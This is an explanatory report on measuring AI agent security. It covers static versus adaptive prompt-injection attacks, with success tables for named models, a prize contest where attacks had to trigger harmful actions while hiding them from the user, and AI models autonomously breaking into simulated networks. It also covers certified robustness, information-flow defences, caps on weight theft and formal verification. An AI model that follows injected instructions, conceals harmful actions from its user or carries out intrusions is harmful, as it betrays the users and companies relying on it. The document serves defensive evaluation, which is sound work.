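Two of the defences aim to prevent prompt injection by changing how the prompt presents outside material. On AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle tasks such as mail and banking, static attacks against these defences succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The team also held a contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, including those where the static attack had failed. The team checked the successes by hand, so false positives from a judge cannot explain the result.

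The 90 per cent figures come from attacks with no tight limit on computing, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it took. They also warn against comparing the defences with one another, since each was tested on its own benchmark. The models involved are now old, but the gap between two tests of the same defence still matters.

Even a defence's static rate depends on the model it protects. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) replayed AgentDojo's attacks against one of those two defences on three open models. The attacks succeeded 43.9 per cent of the time on Gemma, 11.4 per cent on Nemotron and 0.9 per cent on Qwen. The Gemma result was slightly worse than with no defence (39.5 per cent).

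### The same attacks, revised

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built mostly from prompt injections that a working browser agent met on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each, with up to 64 attack attempts per task. The first attempt used the original injection. If it failed, an automated attacker revised the injection using the agent's response and tried again, stopping at the first success.

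| Agent | Success with the original (%) | Success within 64 attempts, with revision (%) | Same, only for goals that change something (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 30.66 | 7.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 65.23 | 28.52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 78.81 | 59.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 92.87 | 83.51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 93.55 | 82.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 95.02 | 90.03 |
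| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 95.41 | 91.41 |

The static test ranked the agents incorrectly for a buyer who expects persistent attackers. Kimi K2 tied for second on the original injections but came last once attackers revised them. Sonnet 5 let through more than three times as many of the original injections as Kimi K2 but resisted the revised ones best.

Some of the increase may come from the extra attempts rather than the revision. For Kimi K2, the ASR@N formula implies that repeating an attack that works 0.59 per cent of the time could succeed on at most about 31 per cent of tasks in 64 independent tries, so revision must account for most of the measured 95 per cent. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 73 per cent, well above the measured 31 per cent, so these figures cannot show how much revision contributed. Sending the unrevised injection 64 times would measure the effect of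 the extra attempts alone.

The last column matters most to the company with the email agent. An injection that only changes the agent's answer might put a false sentence in a summary, but one that makes the agent act can send or delete mail. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted injections that cause actions much better, while the other five agents did not resist them well. Changing vendors would not always have helped, because attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the tasks.

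Chen and colleagues also asked models to classify pages as attacked or clean, separately from any task. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection as an attack in the classification test. A buyer therefore cannot assume that an agent with a high detection score will ignore the attacks it can detect.

### A contest with prizes

Human attackers adapt too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) is the organisers' report on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes, run by the company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no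 sign of it in the agent's reply to the user.

The success rate per attempt ran from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent, after an average of about 320 attempts at each. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise either 0.5 or 35 per cent for Opus 4.5.

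Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so there is no sign that participants were running out of ideas when the contest closed. The steady growth came partly from participants reusing attacks that had worked. A few skilled people also contributed a disproportionate share of the successes, so a contest with different entrants might have produced different rates.

The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed list of attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable, even if a determined attacker could break it.

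By the autumn, attacks replayed from this contest succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The team, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether developers had solved the problem or the attacks had merely gone out of date.

### One defender, four attackers

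To test Gemini, researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools for a user and an attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool. An attack succeeded only if the agent called that tool with practically the right inputs, which a program could check. Sixteen copies of an attacking model worked together on each scenario and could send Gemini at most 320 queries in total. The researchers switched off the filters and other defences that normally surround Gemini, so the test measured the model and not the deployed system.

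The table gives the attack resistance rate, the percentage of scenarios in which every attack failed. The middle four columns cover the first 150 queries, and the last column covers the full budget.

| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
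| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the three weaker Gemini models within 150 queries, although another table in the same study gives 99.1 per cent against one of them. Against an attacker of its own strength, its resistance rate was 87 per cent within the same limit and 66 per cent with the full query budget. With only 100 scenarios, a perfect score is compatible with a true resistance rate as low as about 96 per cent, but chance cannot explain a drop to 66 per cent.

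Google DeepMind issued the model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 and the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon in October. Testing 3.8 Flash against the best attacker in its own series would have given a robustness score of 73 per cent. A month later, the same test with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker would have given 34 per cent, although nobody had changed 3.8 Flash. A robustness score therefore describes how one defender performs against one attacker, and it becomes out of date as attackers improve.

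Test conditions can affect measured resistance as much as the attacker does. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 100 to 92 per cent when Gemini 3.8 Flash, the attacker, could read its reasoning as well as its replies. Letting the attacker learn between scenarios had a much larger effect. When Argon attacked 3.8 Flash, starting with no record of past successes, 3.8 Flash's resistance was 35 per cent if Argon could not carry lessons from one scenario to the next and 5 per cent if it could. The attackers in the table had a fixed stock of earlier lessons, so an attacker that keeps learning might well do better than the table suggests.

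The attackers' goals in this study were harmless, such as recording a health reading while the user was booking a tutor. A model that follows such an instruction might still refuse to leak a password, so the rates may overstate how often an attacker could do damage. Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. The distinction between harmless and harmful instructions is also weak for the email agent, because forwarding a message is an ordinary action that becomes harmful only when the wrong person receives it.

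Buyers would benefit from being able to predict when a robustness score will be out of date. The study compares five attacking models' injection success with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, and finds that models with higher scores mostly succeed more often. Most of that pattern comes from Argon, which scored 87.4 per cent as an attacker. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 54.4 and 32.2 per cent, yet Argon as a target had nearly the same resistance to both, about 97 per cent. A buyer could reasonably order a new test when a much more capable model is released, but could not calculate the new resistance rate from that model's benchmark score.

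### When the search finds nothing

An adaptive attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. Dhouib and colleagues trained models to ignore injections and reduced the success rate of static attacks on Gemma from 39.5 to 1.0 per cent. They then ran a published tool that optimises injections against a particular model. The tool improves its attempts by comparing their scores, but for most combinations of model and defence every attempt scored zero, so the optimisation could not start. These runs could have been reported as 100 per cent resistance. Instead, they wrote that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", left the runs out of their results, and claimed robustness only against static attacks.

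Even when the search does start, the measured success rate depends on the tool. Hofer and colleagues tried two automated methods on the small open model Qwen3-4B, which succeeded 45.2 and 24.1 per cent of the time. Success also depended on which model wrote the attacks. Some models with strong safety training refused to write any, so a test that relied on them would give the defender an excellent score without testing it. Kurakin and colleagues compared their method with the only openly available adaptive attacker they could reproduce, this time with Google's surrounding defences switched on. The available tool broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and theirs broke 6 within 25 queries.

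A search can also be strong but narrow. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, put this as an inequality. Let C be the set of all kinds of attack, and let R_c(f) be the share of scenarios in which system f survives the best attacker restricted to kind c. Someone who tests only a subset S of the kinds measures the weakest result within S. Then

min over c in S of R_c(f) ≥ min over c in C of R_c(f),

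so the test overstates robustness unless S happens to contain the weakest kind. They cite a Google result for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which survived a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios but survived in only 36 per cent when the attacker had to stick to a single kind. The general search had not exhausted even that one kind of attack.

They propose reporting coverage, the share of catalogued attack types that succeeded at least once, alongside the success rate. On one open model, their own search succeeded at least once with more than 90 per cent of the types, while none of the rival attackers passed 65 per cent. A tester who finds no successful attack can use the catalogue to state which types were tried. However, the catalogue may omit the attack that eventually breaks a system. A guarantee covering every attack in a defined set would avoid this weakness, but it would require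 a proof rather than a search.

A low attack success rate may also mean that the agent has stopped doing its job. In tests by Dhouib and colleagues, a filter reduced attack success on Gemma from 39.5 to 16.1 per cent, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 64.0 to 42.9 per cent. Evaluations should therefore report the share of legitimate work completed alongside every resistance rate.

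### Curves instead of single scores

Since one number describes only one attacker with one budget, a better report would plot the share of goals achieved against the budget, in attempts or money, with a separate line for each attacker. A company could find the point that matches its threat model. AISI publishes graphs of this type when it tests models as attackers on simulated networks. They plot the average number of attack steps completed against the amount of text the model processed, with shading for the range between the best and worst runs.

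The two budgets in the Google DeepMind study give the beginning of such a curve. Gemini 4 Argon lost 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and another 21 in the next 170. Losses sped up slightly, whereas with independent attempts they would slow down, because the easiest scenarios would fall first. With 100 scenarios this could be chance, but it is also what one would expect from attackers who learn as they go. Forecasts that assume independent attempts, such as the one by Feng and colleagues, may therefore underestimate what an adaptive attacker will achieve with a larger budget. A curve gives no assurance about budgets larger than those tested, and this one was still falling at the largest.

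### What it costs to break in

Money is easier to compare with the value of what a company is protecting. The cost to break is the least that an attacker would have to spend, in time, money and expertise, to succeed. If preparation costs F, each attempt costs c, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected cost of the first success is

F + c/p.

At ten cents per attempt and a success rate of 0.5 per cent, a successful attack costs an average of $20, plus preparation. In the public competition, attackers averaged about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts can require very little computation. Damianakis and Psounis report 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time per attempt for their attacker, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three other adaptive attackers.

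The computer scientist Stuart Schechter developed the idea of measuring security by price in the early 2000s. He proposed using a market to find the price, with a company offering a reward for a new way to break its product and raising it until somebody claims it. While the reward is unclaimed, there is some reason to think that breaking the product costs more than the reward. Once someone claims it, the company knows that the cost was no higher than the reward, at least for that person. This would give programs the kind of rating that Bellovin said was possible for safes but not for programs.

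The reward can go unclaimed even when the product is easy to break, if few skilled people know about the reward or criminals pay more. Such a market is harder to use for AI systems. A developer can repair a conventional flaw and start the auction again, but may not be able to tell whether a repaired jailbreak is gone or would work again after rewording.

Nasr and colleagues would object to calling a defence secure because it is moderately expensive to break. In cryptography, the computation needed for an attack is a real barrier when it is more than anyone can perform. They do not think a defence deserves similar credit if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours. That standard is right for judging whether a defence works against a well-funded opponent. But a defence that costs $50,000 to break would still be useful to a company whose mailboxes are worth a few thousand dollars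 to a thief.

Such prices can fall sharply. AISI tests whether models can carry out a complete attack on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an earlier range, a small and weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested models on a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into this network, while the two newer OpenAI models did so in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026)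 reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

The $168 is the computing cost under conditions that favoured the attacker. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally restrict their use in cyberattacks. A criminal using the public version would also have to pay to get past those safeguards. Still, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is informative, because the newer model cheaply completed an attack that the older one could not complete at all. This matters to the company with the email agent, since an intruder who controls its mail server does not need to trick the agent.

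In at least one case, however, safeguards have become harder to bypass. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests on the first model, and more than seven hours on the second. A serious attacker could still put in seven hours of expert work. Both figures also measure only human labour, and the results with Gemini 4 Argon suggest that a capable model could do some of that work more cheaply.

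### Do these tests exaggerate the danger?

Attackers in an adaptive test have advantages that real attackers rarely have. A stranger who writes to the email agent doesn't see the agent's reply to its owner, can't reset the mailbox after each failure, and may lose access after a few suspicious messages. In the public competition, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the real world.

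How much this matters depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a block with probability d. The attacker then succeeds before being blocked with probability

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding and a 1 per cent chance of being detected, an attacker who keeps trying has about a 33 per cent chance of succeeding before being detected. If the company improves its monitoring so that it detects 10 per cent of attempts, the attacker's chance falls to about 5 per cent, with no change to the model. An adaptive test with unlimited retries cannot show this benefit.

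The objection is weaker for attackers with many targets. If a criminal sends one message to each of 1,000 similar agents, and each message has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, the criminal can expect five successes and has a 99 per cent chance of at least one. Each company sees at most one attempt. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about agents that process thousands of outside messages a day.

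Attackers can also practise on a copy of the agent that nobody monitors. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so this practice has limits. But the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on every other model in the competition at least 44 per cent of the time, so attacks developed on a strong model may work well on others. An attacker who can rent the model that the company uses has even less reason to worry about whether attacks will transfer.

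"Upper bound" is also too strong a description, because the participants had more information than most criminals but only three weeks, a modest prize, and one turn in which to influence the agent. Damianakis and Psounis are more careful, saying that the results of their own permissive test neither estimate real-world risk nor set a limit on what attackers outside its scope could achieve. A better-equipped attacker, or next year's model, could exceed any of the rates in this section.

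The company can settle part of the dispute by sending test messages from outside and counting how many get through before its mail server blocks the sender or an employee notices. If 20 get through, the first 20 attempts on the curve apply to a lone stranger, but the far end still applies to a criminal group that rehearses its attacks elsewhere.

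## Which security properties can be proved?

A security proof does not depend on how hard testers searched for attacks. But it is hard to find a property that is both precise enough to prove and worth having. Researchers have found such properties for small changes to images, for the routes data can take through an agent, and for a growing share of the ordinary software around a model. They have not found one that guarantees nobody can fool the model, which is what the email agent's owner would most like to know.

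### A guarantee for images

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no input within a defined set changes a system's output. Exact analysis of the network can provide this guarantee, but as of 2019 it had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtained guarantees for much larger image classifiers by wrapping the network in a procedure that is easier to analyse.

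The procedure makes many copies of an image x and adds random noise to each. The original network labels every copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label, A. The noise on each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the label A, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every image that is closer to x than

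R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the value that 99 per cent of draws fall below. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

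The proof takes the worst case among all networks with a given pA, so it holds for any network design. When an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. With two labels, the share labelled A can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 1 leaves at least 63 per cent of the copies with label A, so the smoothed label stays A, and this minimum falls to 50 per cent only at a move of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone, because for any larger change there is some network with the same pA and pB whose smoothed label would switch.

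The defender chooses the noise and samples from it, and the theorem turns an average over that noise into a statement about every nearby image, including any an attacker chooses deliberately.

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender must estimate it by sampling, which still leaves some chance of error. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive label A, the defender can say with 99.9 per cent confidence only that pA is above 0.993. With σ = 0.5, that certifies a radius of about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all received label A, the radius would rise to 1.91, but the defender would have to run the network 100,000 times for one image.

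Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a guarantee that no change to the image within the stated distance would alter the label.

| Distance | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the same classifier with no attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
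| 1.0 | 37 | 57 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 |

A distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. The guarantee holds against any attacker with any amount of computing power, but only within that distance. A sticker that completely changes 100 pixel values moves the picture a distance of 10, and rotating the picture slightly can move it further. The guarantee is also only that the label stays the same, and the label may have been wrong to begin with.

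In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71 per cent at distance 0.5 by placing an existing noise-removing model in front of an existing classifier. Direct analysis of networks has also advanced. The annual competition for verification programs has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, although the properties to be proved concern very small changes to the pixels. By comparison, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. In early 2026 researchers in the field still listed large language models as future work.

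### Why the method carries over badly to language

The main obstacle to useful guarantees for text is that the distance between two texts is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. Network size matters less, because smoothing works with a network of any size. A guarantee over all nearby images is useful because two images a short distance apart look the same to a person. But "Do forward this" and "Do not forward this" differ by one word and call for opposite actions, while two polite versions of the same request may share hardly any words. A guarantee for all texts within a few edits would therefore cover messages that should be treated differently and miss most rewordings.

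Nobody has a mathematical definition of "all inputs that mean the same" or "all malicious instructions". For example, whether "send this to the accountant" is malicious depends on who wrote it and who the accountant is.

Researchers have obtained certificates for language models by limiting them to sets of inputs that can be defined. Some certificates cover every combination of substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms. With five choices for each word, a 100-word message has about 10^70 versions, far too many to test, but a proof can bound the model's behavior on all of them. The proof does not cover changes outside the set, such as reordering the sentence.

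*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes another certificate, which covers jailbreaks that append a string of odd text to a harmful request. The procedure erases tokens (the word fragments a model reads) from the end of a prompt, one at a time up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the procedure rejects the prompt. When the attacker has added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request, so the procedure rejects the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged that request on its own. With d = 20, the procedure was guaranteed to catch a little over 90 per cent of the harmful requests in the paper's test.

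The certificate is therefore only as good as the filter's performance on plain requests, and it does not cover reworded ones. A larger d also means more checks and more false alarms. A limit of 20 requires 21 checks for each message, and if the filter had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, it would reject 19 per cent of harmless messages. The real figure should be lower, because the shortened versions of a message resemble one another.

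Lengthening the list of forbidden things may never be enough to secure an AI system. NIST (2026) announced a proof in June that extends the logic behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof is consistent with Apostol Vassilev's doubts about finite sets of guardrails. Such a limit applies to guardrails that have to judge arbitrary text. It does not rule out proofs about what the surrounding software will allow after someone fools the model.

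### Designs that expect the model to fail

Information-flow control tracks where each piece of data came from and where it may go. Designers can apply it to agents to prove security properties of the software without assuming that the model will behave well.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the mail and extracts values from it, such as a date, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records the source of every value, and checks a policy before each action. Because the first model plans without access to the mail, an instruction hidden in a message cannot add a step to the plan. It can still corrupt a value, for instance by supplying a false address, so the policy must also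 check where the address came from.

FIDES, a design by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, works with labels. One label states who may read a piece of data. If r(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, anything the agent makes from x and y gets the label

r(x) ∩ r(y).

Suppose only Anna and Ben may read the salary list, while anyone may read a stranger's message. A summary made from both gets the label {Anna, Ben}. If the agent tries to send it to the stranger, the software blocks it, regardless of what the model wrote or what influenced its output. A second label records whether the data is trustworthy, and mixing trusted with untrusted data gives untrusted data. The policy can then forbid deletions that untrusted data may have influenced.

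Applied simply, this rule would soon leave the agent unable to act, because everything it did after reading one stranger's message would be untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass along without reading.

If the labels, the policy and the enforcing software are all correct, these designs are guaranteed to block the flows that the policy forbids, however many times an attacker tries. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked offer no such guarantee. The guarantee does not cover harm within the permitted flows. A hostile message can still put a false sentence in Anna's summary, and a user with permission to read the salary list can still misuse it.

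The defence makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, the simulated workplace, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. The average loss of seven points is small, but the company might lose more. A request such as "do what my accountant's message asks" requires the agent to take its next step from the mail, which the design is meant to prevent. The software can ask a person to approve such steps, but a person who approves 50 a day may stop reading them.

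### How long would a theft take?

A company that hosts a valuable model can crudely protect its weights by limiting how much data leaves the building. If the weights occupy S bytes and at most C bytes can leave each day, a thief needs at least S/C days to copy them. With a cap of 1 GB a day, copying 1 TB of weights takes about 1,000 days. This bound doesn't depend on the thief's skill, but it requires a proof that every route out passes through the component that enforces the cap.

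The figure doesn't account for compression or other channels. A thief who can compress the file to a quarter of its size needs 250 days. If the company runs the model at 20 sites, each with its own cap, a thief with access to all of them needs 50 days, and someone who carries the file out on a disk needs one afternoon.

A cap also limits the service. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 GB is 250 million tokens of output a day, which is plenty for one company but too little for a popular chatbot. The cap also protects only large secrets. At a steady 1 GB a day, a 100-kilobyte contract can leak in about nine seconds, so the owner of the email agent needs labels and permissions more than a cap.

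RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes whole facilities designed to protect models from the most capable states. They combine strict partitions, formal methods and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND says operators could build them now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. But a facility that answers questions must let the answers out, so diodes narrow the problem to that exit without removing it.

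### Proofs about ordinary software

All these guarantees depend on conventional programs, such as the interpreter that checks the policy or the component that counts outgoing bytes. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program satisfies a precisely written specification. It used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

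Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) explains that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, in which a test program feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. The team turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Fuzzing could not establish this, because there are about 10^241 different inputs of just 100 bytes. The work took a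 few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found.

Nobody has to read all 180 million lines of proof, because a small core program in the proof system, Rocq, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects a false proof and the model has to try again. The British research agency ARIA took the same view in its 2026 call for AI-assisted verification projects, saying that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

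Such proofs would help the company with the email agent protect its mail server, which has to open attachments from strangers. A memory error in the program that opens them can give an attacker control of the machine, and a proof that no such error can occur rules out that attack. The agent may still obey an instruction in an attachment, even if the server opened it correctly.

The proofs also apply only to particular machine code. They model a program with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. A company that compiles the same library for x86 processors benefits from the bug fixes, but the proofs do not cover the machine code it runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is harder to model and much more widely used, and presents a proof for the complete run of one x86 program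 under Linux. Proofs about compiled code do not require trusting the compiler.

Proofs can establish much more than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs about the software library behind the messaging app Signal. They connect the security of the protocol, including the secrecy of earlier messages after an attacker steals a key, to the unmodified machine code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust the specification and processor model that the proofs rest on, which total about 26,000 lines, the length of several books.

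Work on verifying AI infrastructure is at an earlier stage. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build verified software for serving language models. Many customers' requests may share one graphics processor, so a fault in the serving software could expose one customer's data to another. No test of the model would reveal such a fault.

### What the specification leaves out

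*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a proof depends on the property it states, a model of the machine, assumptions, and a match between the system verified and the system in use. It argues that these boundaries give the evidence a definite meaning and that people should be able to inspect them. That is reasonable, but the inspection is hard, and nothing alerts people to errors in a specification.

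Wi-Fi is a well-known example. Researchers had proved the security of the exchange by which a device and an access point agree on a key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protection in practice without contradicting the proof. The key stayed secret, as had been proved, but the mathematical model did not describe when a device installs the key, which is where the weakness was.

The email agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose the company proves that the software never sends a message to an outside address without an employee's signature. The agent would still satisfy the specification if it copied the salary list into a calendar that outsiders can read, or if an employee signed its messages without reading them.

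Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalise part of the company's code and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that this does not yet show whether the code is correct. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in experts being needed. Still, a checker can only compare a program with the specification it is given. If the same model writes the program, the specification and the proof, one misunderstanding can affect all three.

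"Formally verified" is therefore an incomplete description. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but says the phrase gives him little confidence in a system because people use it to mean so many different things. A buyer should ask which property the vendor proved, for which version, and under what model of the machine.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

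Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to the behaviour of advanced AI in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within that model.

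The advocates' best argument starts from the weakness of testing. According to an opinion piece in Defense One (2025), no amount of simulation or red-teaming can secure a system that keeps learning and adapting. A tester must anticipate what a capable opponent will try, which gets harder as the opponent, or the AI itself, becomes more capable than the tester. Checking a proof does not get harder in this way, and a small program can do it even when nobody trusts or understands the system that produced the proof.

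Sceptics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), reply that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear are physical and social. Proving that an AI's advice will never help anyone cause an epidemic would require data on the state of the world and a model of human biology far more accurate than any that exists. Advocates can answer that a less accurate model is enough if the system blocks all advice that can't be shown to be safe. But the less accurate the model, the more harmless advice the system must block.

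Events in 2026 have strengthened the advocates' case about the effort proofs require, though less than a comparison of 20 person-years with a few weeks suggests. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, a much stronger property than exiting without a crash. The Signal proofs are better evidence because they cover properties users care about. But cryptographers had spent decades defining those properties precisely, and nobody has done the same for "harmful advice".

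Practitioners seem to expect partial guarantees from formal verification. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what the field should work on. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth in importance. It would aim to prevent specific actions, such as unauthorised copying of data, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot eliminate all risks. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company whose products are close to both recommendations.

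Much of the disagreement comes down to whether people can restate a given harm as an event at a boundary a program controls. Theft of weights can be restated as bytes leaving a building, and a leaked salary list as a file reaching someone without permission to read it. Deception, however, happens in the reader's mind. The company could prove that its agent never sends the salary list to a stranger, but it would still have to test whether a stranger can get the agent to tell Anna something false about her pay.

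## How far can the origin of data and models be verified?

A proof covers one version of a program, so it helps the company with the email agent only if its mail server runs that version and not an altered copy. The company has the same worry about two things that nobody has proved anything about: the base model it bought and the mail it used for fine-tuning. Provenance is the record of where such things came from and what people did to them. The word covers four claims, each harder to check than the one above it:

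- Integrity means that the bytes of a file have not changed since a stated moment.
- Authenticity means that a named party vouches for those bytes.
- Lineage means that particular inputs and steps produced the model.
- Completeness means that nothing else went into it.

People easily mistake an accurate record of a model's lineage for a complete one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains a model first on privately collected data and then on the data it has declared. The model was trained on everything the developer declared, but the declaration omits the private data.

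### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The company can compute the hash of the weights it downloaded and compare it with the one the vendor published. A match establishes the file's integrity, unless an attacker who controls the vendor's download page has replaced both the file and the hash. A digital signature removes that weakness because the vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

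Establishing lineage requires statements about how data or a model was produced. A bill of materials lists a product's components, such as datasets, base models and software packages. A build attestation is a signed statement of which inputs and steps produced a file. Two frameworks from ordinary software support such statements. The in-toto framework produces a signed record for each build step, and SLSA defines increasing levels of assurance for the whole process.

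| Claim | The company's question about its agent | Usual tool | Whom or what it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Are these weights the file that the vendor released? | Hash | The source of the published hash |
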